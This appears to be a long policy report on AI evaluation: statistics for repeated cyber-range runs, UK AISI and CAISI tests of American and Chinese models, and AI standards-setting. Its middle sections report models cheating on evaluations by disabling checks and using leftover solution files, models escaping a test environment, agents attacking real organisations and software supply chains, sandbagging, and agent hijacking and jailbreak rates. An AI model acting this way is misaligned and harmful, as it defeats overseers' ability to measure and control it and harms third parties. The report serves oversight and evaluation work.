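Models give different answers to the same prompt, so testers need repeated runs. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of breaking in on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of ten successes in ten runs is p¹⁰. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

A model with a true success rate below 74% would succeed ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. For a model that fails all ten runs, the same reasoning gives an upper bound:

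(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives a lower bound of about 78% on its success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed runs, which gives a lower bound of 76%. Excluding its interrupted run seems fair because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but counting it as a failure would reduce the bound to 66%. That difference is a good reason to decide how to treat interrupted runs before the test begins.

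Ten failed attacks provide only limited reassurance. If the true success rate were 26%, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

These bounds apply only to Zero Energy, because repeating a test on one network doesn't show how other networks would perform. Similarly, for question benchmarks, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions.

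If a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, however often the tester repeats the test. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, because another 100 questions might have suited it better or worse. Only more questions will narrow that range. In NIST's data on 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose between two such models by their benchmark scores might pay more for one that scored higher only because the questions happened to suit it.

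NIST's preferred remedy is a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. This often gives narrower margins of error, but it relies on more assumptions, which the tester has to check and disclose. It also can't make up for having only one network in the sample.

### Comparing with people and earlier models

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps per run, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

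Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts on Zero Energy, a much harder network. This is strong evidence of rapid progress but a poor measure of its speed, because UK AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than the earlier network. Testing Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would give a better measure.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a better comparison because it was tested on the same network as the Astra models. But a pass-or-fail result may overstate the gap. The outside evaluator Irregular also compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success on one set of tasks rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any task at the top level. These improvements are large, but well short of a change from 0% to 100%.

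On long tasks, a moderate improvement in reliability on each step can cause a sudden jump in the success rate. If an attack has 20 steps and the model can't recover from a failed step, 90% reliability on each step gives a 12% chance of finishing (0.9²⁰), while 99% reliability gives 82%. A count of completed steps, like the one for The Last Ones, lets officials see a model getting close to finishing before it first succeeds.

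Sol's scores also show how unreliable difficulty labels are, since it did slightly better on tasks labeled hard than on those labeled easy. Similarly, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty ratings in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. A rule that depends on a model passing "expert-level" tasks should therefore rest on tests of people and models rather than on the writers' labels.

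Even two versions of the same model can be hard to compare. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and solved an industrial control range that no model had solved before. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones three times, but if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The success on the industrial range is stronger evidence that the later version is better.

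Some news coverage compared the five months UK AISI spent building Zero Energy with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra took on its fastest run. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it. A proper human baseline would put skilled attackers on the same network with the same starting access.

### Testing safeguards and behaviour

UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results don't apply to the public versions, whose safeguards need separate testing.

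OpenAI reported that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but 8.5% still got through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Refusals alone are therefore not enough, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. It offers approved security users a version that refuses less often, which needs its own test.

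The result also depends on who attacks and how. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that has withstood a week of human attempts may not withstand this technique. Booz Allen found that one model refused a task that a cyber-tuned version of it carried out.

If anyone can download a model, testers must also try to remove its safeguards through further training. UK AISI did this with open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous biological data from the training set. In October 2026, it reported that the filtering was effective but that further training might undo its effects.

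Zero Energy also did not test whether a model would attack a network on its own initiative, because the testers had told the models to break in. To find that out, testers give a model an ordinary goal and watch what it does. UK AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A ministry that read only the December report would miss this finding.

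### Leaked questions and NIST's secret data

NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026, a testing platform it built to keep test questions out of models' training data. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty.

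The platform opened with three tests and results from a single model (NIST road map, 2026). The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST announcement, 2026). NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. It has set no dates for the four phases of growth, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

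For now, AITE is more useful as an example for other testers than as a source of results. It suits a hospital or agency that wants to know how models perform on its own kind of data, but it offers little to a security ministry, whose most important tests are classified. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for flaws. NIST could ease this problem by publishing a few sample questions and releasing old tests once they are retired.

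Models can also find answers during the test. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The International Network gives examples from automated testing generally, such as searching for answers online, disabling the checks that would mark an answer wrong, and using solution files the testers left behind. It suggests cutting off the internet where possible, isolating the test environment and scanning the records for cheating. Since the scanners are often AI models, people need to check a sample of their decisions.

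Poor isolation can hurt people outside the test. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a testing environment, according to reports cited in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Also in 2026, agents in a routine UK AISI cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI published a report on the incident and later an analysis of why the model involved, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. In October it described new security measures and the work still to do. Running Zero Energy without the internet made the test safer but somewhat less realistic.

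### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It may also hide an ability, which testers call sandbagging. In April 2026, UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

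Testers can remove such clues and search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the International Network regards measuring this as an unsolved problem. UK AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

A model might behave well in a simulated office because it recognises that it is being tested. Such recognition can't explain how the Astra models broke into Zero Energy, because a model that knows the network is fake still has to get through its defences. Governments should therefore trust good behaviour in a test less than a demonstrated capability, and should keep monitoring the model after release.

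### Tests outgrown within months

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Models solved the test the first time the institute used it. It can still distinguish the Astra models from weaker ones, but it can't show how much better the next model is unless it also measures time or cost.

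The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

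At the February rate, the length of tasks that models can complete about doubles in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. To keep the range difficult for another year, its designers would have to aim at tasks about twelve times as long as those models could complete when the work began (2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12). The calculation is rough because the trend comes from narrow tasks, but it suggests that a range designed just beyond today's best model will be too easy by the time it is finished.

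Harder networks are one remedy, and UK AISI has said since April that it wants ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A range with adjustable defences would be better still, because testers could add a security team or remove the foothold without another five months of construction. Tests on real software also leave more room to measure improvement beyond current models. In Booz Allen's tests, nearly every model found a flaw that the testers had planted, but none of the nine frontier models found a genuine unseen flaw in a large software library. That result rests on only one flaw, however, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on Irregular's tasks, which also use real software and hardware.

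### Reporting the result

The main figure in a report should be the typical result. UK AISI published the median cost, $168, along with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used the five-hour figure, about a third of the median time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* even described Zero Energy as "weakly defended", which was true of the April network. An institute can put the median and the main limits in the first paragraph of its report, though it can't control the headlines.

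The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that UK AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for the models' ability on the test network, since a larger budget or a human guide could only have helped. But they aren't a floor for attacks on a real company, because live defenders and having to start from outside the network could both have lowered the success rate.

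The NCSC kept these two questions separate in its advice to British organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, NCSC deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh wrote that the results should not count as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That judgement draws on both the test and the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many real networks are protected, which UK AISI's report couldn't supply.

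Haigh also expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Users will be able to remove the safeguards from these models, so tests with safeguards off will then measure the abilities available to an ordinary attacker.

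## Testing rival countries' models

Governments also test models from rival countries. The free-speech section of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced by AGORA, tells CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The plan also asks for national security evaluations, which may cover foreign influence and Americans' use of foreign AI, according to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

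The State and Commerce Departments had already begun testing Chinese models for political bias. According to *US tests Chinese AI models for ideological bias favoring Beijing, memo reveals*, a Reuters story published in The Telegraph India earlier that month, they were putting standard lists of questions to Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 in Chinese and English. They scored whether the model engaged with each question and how closely its answer followed Beijing's line. A State Department official said they might eventually publish the scores to warn about biased AI.

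### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results, and Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) adds some of the underlying figures.

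- **Ability.** The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%.
- **Cost.** GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. This figure includes retries and tool calls, so a model with a low price per token can still be the more expensive one.
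- **Agent hijacking.** In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to obey such instructions. In one test, R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes 37% of the time, against 4% for the American models.
- **Jailbreaks.** When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
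- **Official narratives.** DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS. V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models.

CAISI called the results preliminary and said that including a model did not mean endorsing it, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was less cautious, calling the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The word "adversary" also appeared in coverage of the results, near the top of South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

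### Later reports

| Model | Published | Ability | Security and safeguards | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Not covered | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind American models | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | Mixed | Not covered |
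| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), with UK AISI | July 2026 | Well below the best American models at cyberattacks | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks | Not covered |

CAISI enlarged its set of questions between its DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking reports and warned readers not to compare the two, so Kimi's 26% does not show that it did much worse than DeepSeek, at 12%. On the new questions, DeepSeek's R1-0528 did about as badly as Kimi in Chinese.

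To calculate DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, CAISI adapted a method from school testing that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

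The overall lag is eight months, but the gap varies widely by subject. V4 Pro scored 96–97% on three mathematics benchmarks, where GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so a company that wants a model for mathematics would notice little difference. On PortBench, a secret CAISI test of translating software into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI got a different result partly because it used benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out, including secret ones. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores.

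Outside estimates broadly support the size of the gap. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. It is less clear whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart shows it widening, whereas an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. In CAISI's next report, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier, which does not fit well with a widening gap.

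*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is narrower and estimates the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit on these tasks, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which matters more to a defender than how it compares with other models.

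Both July reports came out despite the halt to publication that Hindustan Times had reported in June.

### Which American models to compare

CAISI's DeepSeek report based its headline claim about ability on the best American model, which customers could use only through its developer's service. Many people choose DeepSeek because they can download it, and for them the natural American alternative was gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight capability benchmarks that CAISI reprinted in December 2025 and lost on the two cyber ones. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company might have reached the opposite conclusion from Lutnick's about ability.

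The choice of model affects cost comparisons just as much. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This was a demanding comparison, but V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The 35% American cost advantage of September 2025 had not lasted, so quoting it a year later would have misled buyers.

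### Open weights and hosted services

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that an open-weight model can run anywhere, outside its developer's app and that app's filters. CAISI tests Chinese models by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controls. It accesses closed American models through their developers' services.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that ordinary customers get, such as software that screens for dangerous requests. The Chinese models had only the refusals they had learned in training. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on security.

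This is a fair test for a company that plans to run the weights itself and add nothing, but it compares a bare model with a finished product, so it is a poor test of whether Chinese engineers train safer or less safe models. The same problem probably affects the 94% and 8% figures in the DeepSeek report, since Ticong notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally there too. A better design would test each model with and without added filters, where developers allow it, and compare Chinese open weights directly with gpt-oss.

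To calculate V4 Pro's costs, CAISI used the prices DeepSeek charges on its own service, although CAISI ran the model elsewhere. A buyer who pays those prices is using DeepSeek's service, whose security CAISI did not test.

For capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' extra filters, so the Kimi K3 report can't show whether American safeguards would have blocked the same attacks.

The results for GLM-5.2 also show the danger of generalising from one company to a country. CAISI tried the best of 31 public hijacking attacks in each scenario, and none of them worked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models. Anyone determined to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals,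 at a cost of a few thousand dollars in computing according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

### Security and politics in one report

A company whose agent reads customers' emails needs to know how easily an attacker can hijack it, but the agent's views on Taiwan may never come up. For a school or a news service, the political answers could matter more. When one report covers both security and propaganda, readers can easily but wrongly treat a model's propaganda as evidence that it is insecure, or its weak security as evidence of a plot by Beijing. Weak resistance to jailbreaks can simply mean that the model's developer spent little on safety training.

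The political measure also needs more explanation than the security ones. In English, V3.1's rate was only two or three percentage points above the American models', a smaller gap than "four times" makes it sound. Officials in Washington decided which narratives counted as misleading. They could make the test more convincing by also scoring every model on questions where the American government has its own official line.

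Evidence is mixed on whether the censorship carries over to products built on Chinese models. Wong and Fedasiuk, in the article on Chinese governance cited earlier, report that it persists in copies that people run locally, even after researchers strip out basic filters. But CTGT, an American AI company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the new model did not keep the original's evasions. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence for them and the new model answered that there was, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. This is one experiment by a company that sells models trained this way, though not ones based on Chinese models. It suggests that buyers should test the product they will use.

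CAISI's last three reports have no political section. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick whether political tests would resume. A separate political report would have avoided mixing the two subjects while still giving the public the results.

### Why governments test rivals, and why to doubt them

Buyers get little safety information from Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Only nine of those releases had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but buyers can't use results they can't see. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards,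 so CAISI's report filled a gap.

Many American companies already use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. The House Homeland Security Committee and the committee on China warn in a joint report that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. Customers who don't know which model they are using can't check it themselves, which is a good argument for public checks.

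The argument against the Commerce Department testing rival countries' models is that it has a stake in the results. It promotes exports of American AI, and it considered restricting several Chinese AI companies while its staff were testing their models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that officials who were worried about innovation stopped that proposal and others like it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder also suspects that CAISI has a political agenda.

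A tester with a stake in the results can mislead without falsifying anything, by choosing which models to test, which ratio to put in the headline and which reports to release. CAISI's measurements nevertheless look fairly trustworthy. It published findings that V4 Pro was cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, neither of which helped American sellers, and it ran the Kimi K3 tests with the British. Its choice of which reports to release looks less trustworthy. Both reports it released in July, during the halt, were about Chinese models, while the public could not read its assessments of the American models that most Americans use.

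### China's benchmark and the warnings about Claude

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, produces a benchmark that scores models on "sensitive politics". Wong and Fedasiuk report that these questions, which also cover historical issues, count as "content safety", but they cite no scores for American models. Since 2023, China has also required models offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values".

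A model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan would presumably do well on the academy's benchmark and badly on CAISI's test of party narratives. The two governments therefore agree more than they appear to about how Chinese models behave, but disagree about whether that behaviour is a fault. An official in a third country can learn from either score if the report includes the questions and the marking scheme.

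In July 2026, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that Chinese state media were warning that Claude had a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of a system or get data out of it. The report described no test, code or incident that supported the warnings. American officials have similar fears about Chinese models, and Semafor notes that nobody has backed those with solid evidence either.

Good evidence of a backdoor would be something others could reproduce, such as a phrase that makes the model behave maliciously or a record of the software sending a user's files to an unexpected address. Disproving a backdoor is much harder. A tester who doesn't know the secret phrase could try a million prompts and find nothing, and outsiders can't examine Claude's weights because Anthropic keeps them private. Both governments can therefore keep making the accusation for years with little consequence.

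### Checks for any government's report

- Find out which version the testers used, where it ran and which safeguards were on. If these differed between the two countries' models, the security scores apply only to those set-ups.
- Ask for the actual rates behind a ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 36% against 3%, or 0.12% against 0.01%.
- Compare the rival's model with the one you would otherwise use, which may not be the best model from the tester's country.
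- Check whether the testers chose their benchmarks in advance, and whether outsiders can repeat at least some of the tests. With open weights, a university or a foreign institute can do this without the developer's permission.
- Read the tables before the minister's statement, and look for results that the minister would rather not have published. If several reports in a row contain none, be suspicious.
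- Keep political scores apart from security scores, and ask whether the testers put equally awkward questions about their own government to their own country's models.
- Treat a claim about a backdoor as an allegation until someone publishes a way to reproduce it.
- Check the date. A developer can fix a weakness, change its prices or replace the model within months.

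## Writing the standards

A shared test method would make such reports easier to compare. But agreeing on any standard takes years because standards bodies try to satisfy many countries and companies. The EU asks private standards bodies to supply the technical detail of its law, the United States relies on voluntary guidance, and China directs its committees and makes some of their standards compulsory.

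### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC write most of their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. ANSI represents the United States and runs the secretariat.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start; some must also promise experts | About 3 months |
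| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | Often a year or more |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the experts respond | 2–4 months a round |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote on a full draft | 3 months, plus translation |
| Final vote | National bodies vote yes or no; the committee can sometimes skip this | 2 months |
| Publication | ISO and IEC release the text and review it within five years | A few weeks |

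ISO says that developing a standard usually takes about three years. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double more than seven times in that period.

At the enquiry stage, at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must support the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote. If 21 participating members vote yes and nine vote no, the draft meets the first requirement with 70% support. But if two of the other countries also vote no, the draft fails because 11 of the 40 votes (27.5%) are against it.

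Most of the bargaining happens before the vote. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial point, which doesn't require unanimity. A determined minority can therefore delay a draft for months without winning a vote.

### Who takes part and who pays

Individual experts write the standards, and countries vote on them. Each national standards body runs a "mirror committee", which settles the country's position and nominates experts to the international groups. The experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. A large company can send someone to every working group for years, while a charity may have one person to cover them all.

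More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a May 2025 meeting of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, and about 1,000 more worked in national mirror committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Having so many participants brings in plenty of knowledge, but it can't speed up agreement.

Some participants also earn a living from compliance. One member of JTC 21 leads a Norwegian group on risk management, quality management and bias, and also advises clients on the AI Act. This member wrote the Norwegian opinion article *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, published by Digi.no, and discloses the committee role. Experience with clients helps in writing a workable standard, but an adviser has less reason than a small company to object to a complicated one.

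The EU funds some of the other participants in standards-setting. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission listed average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million a year, has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to batteries.

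### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known product of SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI published in December 2023. Consider a company that makes a chatbot for pharmacists. To meet the standard, it would have to:

- decide which products and departments the system covers, and adopt an AI policy that senior managers support;
- assess the risks, such as a wrong dose, and choose how to treat them;
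- compare its choices with a list of 38 controls in an annex, and explain which it applies and which it leaves out;
- assess how the chatbot could affect individuals and society;
- train staff, keep records, audit itself, have managers review the results and correct what went wrong.

An outside certifier then checks that the company does these things. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

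The standard has no minimum score for dosing questions. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious firm and a less cautious one can both be certified for similar chatbots. The company may also replace the underlying model several times before the certificate expires. An auditor would check that the company had a procedure for such changes and had followed it, but would not normally find out whether the new model could help someone make a poison.

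Certification still gives a buyer evidence that somebody is responsible for the system and that records will exist after an accident. A buyer should ask for the scope of the certificate and the list of excluded controls, because a company can get one department certified and advertise the certification everywhere.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy this requirement and decided it could not, because the standard and the Act have different objectives and define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a company's commercial objectives. The Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a lawsuit that the company expects to win cheaply may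 be a small risk even if the person suing was badly hurt.

### Three national routes

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the work | The Commission | Congress, the White House or NIST | Ministries and the state standards body |
| Who drafts | JTC 21, run by private standards bodies | NIST for its frameworks; private bodies for most standards | State-directed committees such as TC260 |
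| Legal force | Voluntary, with a legal benefit once cited | Voluntary | Some mandatory, most recommended |
| Access to the text | Traditionally sold | NIST's documents are free; private standards often aren't | Mandatory standards are free |

### The European Union: standards that support a law

Since 1985, EU legislators have tended to write "essential requirements" into product laws and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission sends a formal request to the standards bodies. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The committee drafts the text, the national members run a public enquiry in which anyone interested can comment, and a formal vote normally follows.

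The Commission then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, EU law presumes that a firm following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. Seven Commission officials were observers on JTC 21 in early 2026. They explain the law to the experts but do not vote or draft.

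So far this process has produced one cited standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports, and published it in July. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

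That presumption is narrow. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can use EN 18286 to show that it manages quality properly, but the standard gives it no presumption that its training data are suitable, its predictions accurate or its human oversight adequate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", which is an overstatement because the standard is only the first part of a larger set.

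### Missed deadlines and the digital omnibus

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. They had warned in April 2025 that work would continue into 2026, Euronews (2025) reported.

A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives three reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

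The original deadline also looks unrealistic. It allowed 23 months, although a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 took about 38 months from request to publication, which was later than the Commission had planned but still faster than average. Legislators set dates for legal duties before they had good reason to think the standards would be ready.

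In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "exceptional". Small groups of selected experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well at the enquiry stage could be published without a formal vote. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the move. Their objection is serious because the selected experts decide how to handle the difficult comments, and countries lose a last chance to reject the result. The case for the measures is that countries still vote at enquiry, and that even a perfect procedure does little for firms if their legal duties begin before the standard is ready.

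On 19 November 2025 the Commission also proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The start of the high-risk rules would then depend on whether support tools, including harmonised standards, were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen denied that the EU was retreating and said the aim was to have the tools ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

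The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, uses fixed dates instead. According to the law firm Cooley, it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
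| AI in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates seem the better choice. If legal duties start only when a standard is ready, companies that dislike those duties gain from delay, and some of them have experts on the committee. A fixed date gives everyone a reason to finish. But it again creates the risk that duties will take effect before the standards are ready. Most of the standards were still in development in October 2026, and the first new deadline is less than a year away. Companies will need some of that time to read the standards and change their products.

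An article in Digi.no advises firms to keep preparing, because the requirements have not changed and the standards will make compliance clearer rather than easier. The Act does not require anyone to use a harmonised standard. This is sensible advice for a large firm with lawyers, but a small firm may find it expensive to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and then learn that the standards committee interpreted it differently.

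The Commission can fall back on "common specifications", technical rules that it can adopt itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to use them for the AI Act, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. In October it proposed a wider reform of European standard-setting, with clearer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications. It hopes to cut the average time from six years to four, which would still have been too slow for the AI Act's first timetable.

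### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

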